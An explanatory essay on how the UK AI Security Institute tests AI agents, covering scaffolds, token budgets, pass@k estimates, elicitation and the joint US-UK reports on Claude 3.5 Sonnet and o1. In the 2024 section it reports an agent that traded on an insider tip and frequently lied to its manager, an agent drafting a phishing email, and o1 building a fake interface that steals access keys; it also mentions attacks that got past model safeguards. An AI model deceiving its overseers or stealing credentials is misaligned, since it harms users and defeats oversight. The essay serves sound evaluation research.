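# How the UK AI Security Institute tests AI agents and draws out their capabilities

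## What AISI does and how an agent is tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, for abilities that could endanger national security or the public, such as hacking. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. Until then, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so the published scores are only part of the record.

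The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not act as a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. The government saw a need for a public tester because, at the time, the companies that built the models did most of the testing and nobody outside could check their results.

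The institute got its new name on 14 February 2025, when the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, presented the name as a better description of what the team had always done. That is mostly fair, though the 2023 paper did list biased outputs among the subjects for early evaluations. Cyber misuse, the subject of most of the agent tests, was part of the work from the start. In mid-2026 AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. That July the government broke up AISI's parent department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

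AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary arrangements. It has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The weakness of these arrangements showed in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, the Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that the request had been dropped, and the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. A month later, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary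 cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

Testers' access to a model matters politically, and it also affects the model's scores. Testers who have a model for only a short time before its release have little time to learn how to get good work out of it.

### One attempt at one task

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a system that can also carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It does this with a scaffold, ordinary software around the model that lets the model use tools, act in steps and keep track of what it has done.

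The simplest common scaffold is the ReAct loop (short for "reasoning and acting"). AISI and its American counterpart describe one in their joint report on o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Much of the testing used capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which the agent has to find a "flag", usually a random string, in a target system.

To begin an attempt, the scaffold sends the model a prompt that describes the task and lists the tools the model may use. AISI kept the task description short to preserve the difficulty. Its sample prompt contains a web address, a statement that the flag is there, and an instruction to find it. The model replies with some text and a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a particular command, such as one that fetches the page at that address. The scaffold turns the request into a real command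 and runs it inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. It then adds the result, perhaps a page of code or an error message, to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model, and the process repeats.

The o1 agents had a command line, a Python interpreter, and tools for creating and editing files and submitting answers. For cyber tasks they also had Ghidra, a program that translates compiled software into code a person can read. On most tasks, submitting an answer ended the attempt. On some tasks where a real user could easily tell whether the answer was right, the agent could keep trying after a wrong answer until it succeeded or ran out of time.

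A CTF is scored automatically by checking whether the agent submitted the right string. This makes it easy to run hundreds of attempts, but the score doesn't show how far an agent got or why it failed. An agent that found the security hole but got the last command wrong gets the same zero as one whose tools never worked. To tell these apart, someone has to read the transcript, the full log of the attempt. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that many transcripts run to dozens of pages.

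### Budgets

Something has to stop an agent that is getting nowhere. In the US half of the o1 tests an attempt failed once the model had produced 100 messages, with one tool call in each, without submitting the flag. Other tests set a token budget, a cap on the total text that the agent may read and write during an attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

The two kinds of limit behave differently because, in a plain ReAct loop, the model rereads the record of its earlier steps at every step. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record, the model reads about 50,000 tokens of history at the hundredth step and about 2.5 million over all 100 steps. If the budget counts every rereading, the late steps of a long attempt use far more of it than the early ones.

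The limit testers set can change which model looks best. In the o1 tests, o1 was no quicker than the most efficient of the other models on challenges that took few messages, but it pulled ahead later and kept solving new challenges at message counts where the others had more or less levelled off. A limit of 20 messages would have hidden much of that lead. By March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular were arguing in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

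### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is AISI's term for work done after training to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists techniques including better prompts, tool access, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training would have.

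The scaffold alone can greatly affect how well an agent performs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared a simple ReAct agent with the best scaffolds from outside developers on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems. The better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, when the gap was widest. The gap has since narrowed, and AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference.

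Elicitation involves trial and error. If testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks whose results they later report, the agent may end up suited to those tasks and little else, and its score will overstate its general ability. Testers therefore keep a development set of practice tasks, on which they can change whatever they like, and a separate test set of tasks used for the reported score. For o1, AISI's test set was 47 cyber challenges, and its development set was a different group of challenges in the same format.

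In practice, the development tasks and the full test are not completely separate. The o1 testers tried the agent on development tasks, fixed the problems they found and ran the full test. Some problems remained, so they went back to the development set to reduce them, then ran the full test again and reported on that second run. By then they had seen the agent fail on the test tasks, even though they used the development set to make their fixes. This is hard to object to when the fixes are for faults like garbled tool calls, which the early version of o1 did produce, because testers can't measure an agent's hacking skill if it can't format a command.

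A company advertising a product also wants a high score, but a score that is too low does different harm in the two cases. If a coding assistant could solve 60% of a set of problems and its maker's test shows 20%, the maker loses some sales and has every reason to look for the mistake. Customers will probably find it anyway. If the test instead measures skill at breaking into networks, officials may read 20% as reassurance and prepare for less than they should. The people who might misuse the model aren't bound by the testers' 100-message limit or scaffold, and they have months to experiment. The mistake may be discovered only when one of them succeeds. The developer also has less reason to look for it, since a low score for dangerous skills is good for business.

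The 2023 founding paper described this worry as a gap between what systems can do and what evaluators manage to measure. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged a similar gap in their tests of o1. They had limited time with the model, expected users to discover techniques that they had not, and spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. Evaluators therefore often present a score as a lower bound, though that claim holds only under certain conditions.

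Scores that are too high also do harm. They can lead to unnecessary restrictions, and too many false alarms would put at risk the goodwill AISI depends on for access to models. Still, AISI's published reasoning suggests it would rather try too hard to make a model succeed than not hard enough.

### Pass@k

One way to draw out an agent's capabilities is to give it several attempts at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt. AISI's cyber results for o1 mostly used pass@10.

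Take one task, and say that the agent has a chance p of solving it on any given attempt. Say too that the attempts are independent, which is reasonable if each one starts afresh with no memory of the others. The agent fails once with probability 1 − p, and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So an agent that fails nine times out of ten will usually succeed at least once in ten tries.

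Nobody knows p in practice. Testers have a count: c successes in n attempts, where n is at least k. The standard estimate imagines drawing k of those n attempts at random and asks how likely it is that the draw includes a success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures, which gives:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k failures in all, every draw of k attempts must include a success, so the estimate is 1. For one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the successful one. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 straight into the first formula would give 41%. That method gives estimates that are too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less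 than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

When n and k are both 10, as in the o1 tests, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1. If the test is repeated with the same model, a task with p = 0.1 will count as solved about two times out of three. Running more than k attempts per task would reduce this variation but take more compute.

A worse mistake is to average p over all the tasks before applying the formula. If one task is impossible for the agent (p = 0) and another has p = 0.2, the average is 0.1, and the formula again gives 65%. But the agent will never solve the first task, and it has about an 89% chance of solving the second within ten attempts, so the true pass@10 is about 45%. Averaging first overstates pass@k whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

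Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. US AISI ran o1 ten times on each of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection of CTFs, and the average success rate per attempt was 34.5%. With that rate and k = 10, the formula predicts that o1 should solve about 98.5% of the challenges, but it solved 45%. It never solved 22 of them and solved at least 12 every time, which left very few where another attempt could help.

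Whether pass@1 or pass@10 is the better guide to danger depends on the attack. US AISI and UK AISI justify pass@10 on the grounds that, for many tasks, a user can quickly check whether the agent has succeeded and run it again if not. That reasoning fits someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, but it fits an intruder in a live network poorly, because the first clumsy attempt may set off an alarm.

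The 45% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which mostly reflects the small number of tasks and how much they differ. US AISI and UK AISI say that their error bars leave out how much the results might change with a different agent design. That effect could be large. In 2025, AISI and its partners abroad focused a joint agent-testing exercise on method because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could have a large effect on results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues warn that a low score at a single tight budget may reflect the set-up rather than the model's underlying ability. For any score that AISI publishes, it therefore matters how much is due to the model and how much to the scaffold, budget and number of attempts that the testers chose.

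## The first published agent tests and lessons, 2024

AISI's first published account of AI agents, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), describes demonstrations for policymakers. AISI and its partners showed them what agents could do at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where the British government launched the institute.

In one demonstration, the research organisation METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, told an agent to steal the login details of a university student who had volunteered as the target. The agent made a plan and, in one run, researched the student accurately and drafted an email asking for the details. It didn't complete all the steps needed to set up an email account and build a fake university website. In another, the safety research group Apollo Research had an agent manage the shares of a fictional company that was in trouble,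 and a "colleague" passed it an illegal insider tip. The agent bought the shares 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about the tip.

AISI said that none of this was robust evaluation research, and that the trading example does not show how often agents would behave this way in real use. It listed agent evaluations as one of its four kinds of test, along with sets of questions, probing by experts, and studies of whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks.

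At that point AISI planned to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. The worry is reasonable, since a developer that knows the tasks can train a model on them. But if the agent's design is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak agent. AISI soon relaxed this policy considerably. AISI's *Blog* dates the open-source release of Inspect, its testing software, to 21 April 2024, and a month later AISI published the tools, budgets and numbers of attempts behind a set of agent scores.

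### The May 2024 tests

AISI (2024) released those scores on 20 May in a post called *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had run the tests in April, according to AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, on five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models these were, or whether AISI had the latest versions. Outsiders therefore couldn't put the same model in a different scaffold to see if it did better.

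The agent was a version of the ReAct loop with a Python interpreter, a command line and tools for editing files. AISI checked it on GAIA, a public benchmark for general AI assistants, where it scored 25%. A scaffold called FRIDAY scored 24%, and the leader, MAE v0.1, scored 32%. AISI took this to confirm that its scaffold was close to the state of the art. That seems fair for second place, though the leader's score was more than a quarter higher. AISI didn't say which model it used for the check, so it's hard to know how much of the gap came from the scaffolds.

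AISI sorted the agent tasks by how long it estimated an expert software engineer would need to complete them. It took short tasks from GAIA and METR's public collection and long tasks from METR's collection, and wrote one additional short task and one additional long task itself. Some tasks had several variants of similar difficulty, such as different faults on a Linux machine.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
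| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a human expert | Under 1 hour | Over 4 hours, up to 20 |
| Examples | Fixing a Linux machine, making a web server | Building a web app, improving an agent framework |
| Token budget per attempt | 300,000 | 10 million |
| Attempts per variant | 10 | 5 |
| Purple and Blue models | Completed 20–40% | Completed none |
| Green model | Completed under 10% | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because AISI wrote in one sentence that Green had attempted the long tasks and in another that it hadn't. AISI concentrated on the more capable models for some tests and gave no agent results for Red and Yellow.

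Long tasks got 33 times the token budget of short ones, but this may have allowed far fewer than 33 times as many steps. Suppose again that each step adds 500 tokens to the record and that the budget counts the whole record each time the agent rereads it. Then 300,000 tokens last for about 34 steps and 10 million for about 200, roughly six times as many. AISI didn't say how it counted tokens. It also didn't publish scores at other budgets, so it is unclear whether more tokens would have helped the agents on short tasks.

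AISI had no tasks between one and four hours long. Purple and Blue could do some of the shorter tasks and none of the longer ones, so their success must have faded out somewhere in that range, but the tests can't show where. Five attempts at a task is also not many, since an agent with a 20% chance of completing it will fail all five about a third of the time. Failing every attempt across several tasks, with at least two models, is much firmer evidence than failing every attempt at one task, and it does show that these agents were bad at long tasks. In its summary, AISI went further and said that no current model could tackle them, which is a lot to conclude from two or three models in one scaffold.

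AISI also looked at why attempts failed. On short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in code. On long tasks, they started with good plans but then didn't test their work enough or didn't correct early mistakes. They sometimes invented restrictions or treated unfinished parts of the task as finished. Some attempts at long tasks did reach the first milestones.

A better scaffold might have prevented some of these failures, for example by making the agent run its code before submitting it or by having a second model check whether a step had worked. AISI did not report rerunning the tests with such changes, so its list of failures describes the model and scaffold together.

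### The cyber tasks

To test hacking skills, AISI used 83 public capture-the-flag challenges aimed at high-school students, 12 aimed at university students, and 10 that experts had written for it privately. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they could sometimes work out what a compiled file did but made no progress on any other kind of problem.

AISI scored these challenges by pass@3 and the software tasks by pass@1, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly. An agent with a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would score 30% by pass@1 and about 66% by pass@3.

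AISI used private challenges to check for memorisation. The public challenges and their solutions may well have been in the models' training data, so a model could have solved them by recalling answers, which wouldn't show that it could hack. The models did about as well on the private set, and AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. This was the right kind of check, but with only ten challenges, each worth ten percentage points, it could easily have missed a modest advantage from memorisation.

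For the harder CTFs in its first published tests, AISI used a special scaffold with dedicated security software, to match the tools that human players have. It was already adapting the agent to the task where it thought the standard agent would limit the model's performance.

AISI repeated the founding paper's warning that models might perform differently in real use than in its tests. It was also working on more kinds of scaffolds, including some in which several agents interact.

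### What an outside tester needs

Five months later, in October, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* was much blunter about AISI's elicitation. AISI used prompts, model settings, extra training, ways round safeguards, and scaffolds, but said it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve. It also said that how fully any test can bring out a model's capabilities is an open scientific question.

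AISI asked the companies for a "helpful only" version of each model alongside the version meant for release. A helpful-only model lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful instructions. Without one, testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. AISI also wanted to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular kind of task.

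AISI also wanted regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the people at the company who knew the model best. They could tell AISI which elicitation techniques worked and share the results of the company's own tests, which AISI could compare with its own. If the company's agent solves half of a set of problems and AISI's agent solves a tenth of a similar set, something is probably wrong with AISI's agent.

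AISI thought outside testing was valuable partly because it was independent of the companies, and it didn't want to reveal its full methods to them. It also raised the idea of guarantees that a company would not log the tests. So a company has to give advice on tests it can see only in part, and AISI has to trust that the advice is good.

Testing also took time. AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called a pilot and an ideal still to be reached. The lightest used automated tests that took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. The second added manual elicitation tailored to the model and took another week or two. The third, which involved full probing by experts and sometimes studies of human users, could take several weeks.

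In this design, a tier starts only if the previous one finds something worrying or surprising. AISI had low confidence that the first tier showed a model at its best, and the serious elicitation came in the second. So a model with a dangerous skill that appears only after careful elicitation could look ordinary in the first tier and never reach the second. AISI knew that false negatives were possible and left open how well the lighter tests could substitute for the heavier ones. It also hadn't settled how much effort to spend on each model, which affects comparisons because a model tuned for two weeks has an advantage over one tuned for two days.

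To save time once a model arrived, AISI wrote its plans, elicitation rules and draft reports in advance. It settled the final prompts and settings only after it had the model. It was also considering doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one due for release, though it was not yet clear how similar the two needed to be.

### The bounty

In November, AISI's *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty* offered to buy or license state-of-the-art scaffolds from outside developers if they improved performance on planning, execution and coding tasks. Developers had to deliver them as "solvers", the components that carry out tasks in Inspect, together with any tools they needed. AISI had a list of existing scaffolds it wanted people to rebuild in this form, and it also welcomed new ideas. AISI said it wanted to avoid underestimating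 what models could do.

The same programme paid for new test tasks, at an indicated £100–200 per hour of development and usually £3,000–15,000 per task. Black, Arbeid and colleagues set the rules for these tasks in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*. Task builders were to use Inspect's basic agent by default and write their own if that would materially improve performance. They also had to run the task on a frontier model and check the logs for tool failures that might lower the score. Black and colleagues recommended asking an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier, and an agent without those tools will appear less capable than it is.

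The bounty makes little sense unless AISI believed that its agents were leaving some capability unused, as it had said in October. This does not necessarily mean that AISI thought its agents were poor. It could have considered its own scaffold decent and still found it cheaper to buy a better one than to build it, and the GAIA ranking had shown that a better one existed.

Interest was higher than expected, and AISI moved the deadline for first proposals from 30 November to 14 December, with finished work due by 15 March 2025. AISI's *Blog*, with entries up to late October 2026, has no post on the results, and AISI doesn't appear to have announced which scaffolds it bought, if any.

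### Principles and measurements

Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that AISI had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024. The public evidence on agents still came from the May update, which supports only some of what AISI was saying by the autumn. AISI had measured the agent's rank on GAIA, the success rates on short tasks, the failure on long ones and the similar results on private and public CTFs. GAIA also gives some support to the claim that scaffolds matter, since different scaffolds got different scores, although the models inside them may have differed too.

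AISI based its request for models without safeguards on experience, and published no comparison of the same agent with and without safeguards. The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from the safeguard tests in the May update, which used single questions. Asked directly, even the most compliant model answered only 28% of AISI's private harmful questions, so safeguards can hide what a model knows. But under fairly basic attacks, all four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question, and the attacks caused no substantial drop in accuracy on a separate set of harmless questions.

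I doubt this means testers can simply break the safeguards themselves when they test agents, because an agent has to keep cooperating for dozens of steps and one refusal may end the attempt.

 That is an argument, though, and AISI had no published measurement to settle it.

AISI published even less evidence that the time and developer's advice it asked for would change its results. It could have tested a model after one week and again after four, or before and after a briefing from the developer, but it published no such comparison in 2024. Its admission that it was far from the ceiling was likewise a plausible judgement, but AISI did not estimate how far.

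Keeping practice tasks apart from test tasks was already standard in machine learning. AISI had done this in May for its attacks on safeguards, which it tuned on one set of questions and scored on another. It described no such split for the agents, and it used GAIA both to check the scaffold and to supply some of the short tasks. If AISI adjusted the scaffold in response to its GAIA results, the short-task scores may be a little too high.

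## The joint US–UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, UK AISI and US AISI published two joint technical reports on models they had tested before release. One covers an upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, and the other covers o1. Both reports include the model's name and many scores for individual tasks, so outsiders could check far more than they could after the May tests. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the reports to 19 November and 18 December, a few weeks after the models came out. The developers had seen the findings before releasing the models.

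Anthropic kept the model's name when it upgraded it, so the institutes called the October version "new" and the June version "old".

US AISI and UK AISI had access to the new Sonnet for a limited period, and each ran its own tests. They ran the model in one simple agent, a ReAct loop, and used a development set to adjust the prompts and tools. For most tasks, they gave the model ten attempts. Within each test, every model got the same number of attempts and messages. They tested o1 in much the same way.

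For hacking, US AISI used Cybench and AISI used its own 47 challenges. For software work, US AISI used MLAgentBench, a public set of challenges in which an agent must make a machine-learning model better or faster. US AISI scored the agents on a scale where 0% is the unimproved model and 100% is the best human result. AISI used a suite of software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR's. It now called a task long if an expert would need an hour or more, whereas in May its long tasks had all been over four hours.

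US AISI also made its MLAgentBench agent keep working on a problem before it could submit an answer. In the Sonnet tests, the submission tool returned an error until the agent had used a third of its 60 messages.

### What a reference model is for

A score of 36% on a set of hacking tasks is hard to interpret on its own, because the tasks might be easy, or a few might be broken and impossible to solve. If testers run an older model, called a reference model, on the same tasks in the same agent, these problems affect both scores, and the difference between the scores is a better guide to what the new release adds. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI's public summary of the Sonnet tests, the comparisons were meant only to assess this relative improvement.

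The reference models for the new Sonnet were the old Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early version of o1). For o1, the institutes used these three models and the new Sonnet.

AISI rated its hacking challenges by the skill a person would need. There were 29 at the "technical non-expert" level (someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge) and 14 at the "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience). The new Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice tasks (five of 14) within ten attempts, while the old Sonnet solved 82% and 29% (four of 14).

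So the new Sonnet apparently gave would-be hackers little that they couldn't already get from the old one, which had been out for four months. The institutes also used models that had been public for a while as a reference point for real-world impact. If people have had a model for months without much visible harm, a new model with about the same scores probably won't change much either.

I think this is a sensible argument, but it only works if people have already worked out how to misuse the old model. It also can't show that the old model was safe. Small gains can also accumulate unnoticed. If five releases in a row each solve one more apprentice task than the last, each difference will be within the margin of error, but the fifth model will be much better at hacking than the model that preceded all five.

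The comparisons also did not account for cost. A hundred messages from o1, which reasons at length before it acts, can take far more computation than a hundred messages from GPT-4o. The institutes acknowledged that users can often improve results by paying for more model calls, so a cheaper model with a lower score might do just as well if users spent the same amount on each.

### Tuning the agent to one model

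An agent may also suit one model better than another. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their agents in the Sonnet tests were "particularly optimized" for the two Sonnets. They said this was meant to give a conservative estimate of whether the new Sonnet was much better than the reference models at potentially harmful tasks, but that it could also create arbitrary differences, especially small ones, between models.

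To see when the defence works, suppose that each model has a score it could reach in an agent that suited it perfectly, and that the actual agent makes it fall short by some amount. Then:

measured gain = real gain + (reference model's shortfall − new model's shortfall)

Tuning the agent for the new model brings that model's score closer to what it could achieve but doesn't do the same for the reference model, so the measured gain is too large. Suppose both models could solve 50% of the tasks. If the new model solves 48% with an agent tuned for it and the reference model solves 40% with the same agent, the new model appears to be eight percentage points better, even though the two are equally capable.

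This is conservative in that it errs towards alarm. If the new model has every advantage and still barely beats the reference model, the real gain is probably small. For example, in an agent tuned for the Sonnets, the new Sonnet solved 32.5% of Cybench challenges within ten attempts, while o1-preview solved 35%. This makes it hard to argue that the new Sonnet was a big advance in hacking ability.

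The defence is much weaker when the new model scores higher. GPT-4o solved none of the apprentice tasks in AISI's tests, and some of the new Sonnet's lead there could have come from the agent. Tuning the agent probably can't explain the whole lead, since GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task. But the institutes didn't publish results for GPT-4o in an agent tuned for it, so we don't know how much of the lead came from tuning.

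The argument hardly applies to the old Sonnet. The institutes had tuned the agents for both Sonnets, so the shortfalls should have been similar and the comparison fairly even. The comparison could even have favoured the old model, because testers had had access to it since June and had the new one only briefly.

That last possibility is the dangerous one, because if the new model has the larger shortfall, the measured gain is too small and falsely reassuring. This can easily happen when a new model works differently from the ones testers are used to, as o1 did.

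The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and they thought a version of o1 with better tool use might score higher on many of the tests. For its software and reasoning tasks, AISI had run the development set on the new Sonnet and GPT-4o, fixed the errors that stopped tasks from working, and done no further tuning to raise scores. o1 therefore ran in an agent that AISI had debugged largely on other models. It scored 50% on software engineering, compared with 67% for the new Sonnet.

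The oddest result was on a set of tasks called Bugged Tools, in which the agent has to use tools that may be faulty and notice when they are. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the new Sonnet. o1's figure comes from 10,000 attempts, so the gap wasn't due to chance. o1 may have been worse at noticing faulty tools, or it may have had trouble calling tools, which would probably also lower its score. The institutes didn't say which explanation was right. o1 beat every reference model on GAIA, where agents also need tools, which is evidence against the tool-calling explanation.

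Bugged Tools accounted for most of the gap between the two models' overall results. Across AISI's 14 kinds of short task, o1 had an average success rate of 55% per attempt, against 60% for o1-preview. If o1 had matched o1-preview on Bugged Tools, with all else unchanged, its average would have been about 59%.

A fairer method would be to tune an agent for each model with equal effort and compare their best results. That multiplies the work, and the institutes were short of time. A quicker check would be to run the new model and one reference model in each other's agents, which would at least show how much the tuning mattered.

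### The same model tested twice

The new Sonnet was the model under test in the first report and a reference model in the second, so many of the same tests were run on it twice. The scores below come from US AISI and UK AISI's reports on Sonnet and o1. The MLAgentBench row averages the eight challenges for which both reports give a score.

| New Sonnet's score | Sonnet report, November 2024 | o1 report, December 2024 |
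| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, pass@1 | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| Cybench, pass@10 | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| AISI hacking tasks, non-expert, pass@10 | 90% | 90% |
| AISI hacking tasks, apprentice, pass@10 | 36% of 14 | 46% of 13 |
| MLAgentBench, average attempt | 58% | 49% |

The drop on MLAgentBench is surprising because US AISI had raised the message limit from 60 to 100, but it had also changed the time limit. In the Sonnet tests an agent could in principle run its tools for ten hours, ten minutes at a time, while in the o1 tests it had two hours in total. Training a machine-learning model takes time, so this may well have mattered more than the extra messages. The old Sonnet dropped too, from 44% to 30% on the same eight challenges. GPT-4o also dropped, from 31% to 24% going by its scores on the individual challenges, which a change in tuning that hurt only the Sonnets wouldn't explain.

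o1 scored 48% on MLAgentBench. Anyone who compared this with the 57% published for the new Sonnet in November would have thought o1 was clearly worse at the work. Against the new Sonnet's rerun in the o1 tests, the two were level. This is a good reason to run the reference models again each time instead of copying their old scores.

By contrast, the new Sonnet's apprentice-level hacking score rose from 36% (five of 14 tasks) in the Sonnet tests to 46% (six of 13) in the o1 tests. AISI had 47 challenges both times, so it may have changed one task's difficulty rating or replaced a task. Removing a task that the new Sonnet had failed would only have raised the score to 38% (five of 13). Assuming the 13 tasks were among the original 14, the new Sonnet must have solved at least one task in the o1 tests that it had failed in the Sonnet tests.

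Luck could easily account for a difference of one task. The old Sonnet failed a challenge called "my first pwnie" in all ten attempts in the Sonnet tests and solved it once in ten in the o1 tests. But the institutes had also changed the agent, and the error-recovery methods they added for o1 could have helped the Sonnets too. The new Sonnet itself may also have differed, since the institutes used a pre-release version for the Sonnet tests and the public version for the o1 tests. They published no results for the earlier agent with the public model, so there's no way to separate these explanations.

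US AISI and UK AISI also reported two different scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks. In the summary of the cyber tests, o1 solved 46% of them, the same as the new Sonnet. In AISI's results section, o1 solved 36% of the 13 tasks and the new Sonnet 46%.

Six out of 13 tasks is 46%, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. The 36% in the results section may be a copying error, since the 79% and 36% given there for all tasks are exactly o1's scores on the smaller group of tasks that test finding vulnerabilities. But someone could instead have copied the new Sonnet's 46% into the summary by mistake. With either figure, o1 wasn't ahead of the new Sonnet on AISI's hacking tasks, and on the non-expert tasks it scored 79% against the new Sonnet's 90%.

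On Cybench, however, o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. o1 might not have solved the last one if US AISI had repeated the test.

### Ten attempts instead of one

The o1 report has the fullest figures on how much repeated attempts help. Each cell below gives the average score for one attempt, then the score for ten. For MLAgentBench, the second number is the average of each challenge's best result.

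| Test | o1 | o1-preview | New Sonnet | Old Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | 34.5% → 45% | 25.8% → 35% | 29.8% → 35% | 26.2% → 32.5% |
| AISI short tasks | 55% → 84% | 60% → 80% | 58% → 81% | 46% → 72% |
| AISI long tasks | 12% → 50% | 7% → 33% | 22% → 50% | 18% → 50% |
| MLAgentBench | 48% → 81% | 49% → 78% | 49% → 73% | 30% → 62% |

The gains are large almost everywhere. They are smallest on Cybench, where most challenges were either easy for o1 or far too hard for it. On AISI's short tasks, o1 is behind o1-preview and the new Sonnet on a single attempt but slightly ahead of both after ten. These gaps are smaller than the standard errors, so I wouldn't conclude much about which model was better. But if a tester had reported only one of the two scores, readers' impression of the ranking would have depended on which one.

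o1's rise from 12% to 50% on long tasks looks dramatic, but it depends on very little data. There were only four long tasks, of three kinds, and o1 succeeded in four of its 40 attempts. It built a fake copy of Anthropic's interface that steals users' access keys in three attempts out of ten, and it fixed one of two broken training runs once. It never managed to write an efficient program for removing duplicates from a dataset, which would take an expert about six hours. US AISI and UK AISI averaged the pass@10 scores of 100%, 50% and 0% for the three kinds of task to get 50%. One fewer lucky attempt at the training run would have made it 33%.

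The successes were all on tasks of one to two hours, which is consistent with AISI's finding in May that agents failed every task over four hours. The two sets of results look less similar than they are because the definition of "long" changed.

AISI gave o1 only three attempts at each GAIA question but included the results in the pass@10 average for short tasks. GAIA made up three of the 14 kinds of short task, so with ten attempts at every question, o1 would probably have scored a little above 84%.

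On MLAgentBench, US AISI picked the best of ten attempts using the same data it used to score them, which slightly raises the result. A real user would have to choose using separate data and might sometimes choose wrongly. The institutes thought this bias was small and that the best-of-ten score still better reflected how someone would use the model.

Repeated attempts can help even when nobody can check the answers. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, US AISI let o1 use Python, asked it each question 20 times and took the most common answer. With this method, o1 matched human experts, although its single answers were worse than theirs on average. The method works when a model's correct answers agree with one another more often than its wrong answers do.

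### Helping the agent along

An automated score doesn't show how close an agent came to solving a task, so in the Sonnet tests AISI also had a person help the agent with tasks it had failed on its own. The aim was to find the least outside knowledge or work the model needed to succeed.

AISI helped the agent in two ways. In "hinting", the tester put more information about the solution in the prompt, such as a detailed description of the security hole. In "trajectory intervention", the tester watched the agent work and could approve, edit or regenerate each output, or give advice. If the agent got stuck, the tester could help it past that point and see whether it could do the rest.

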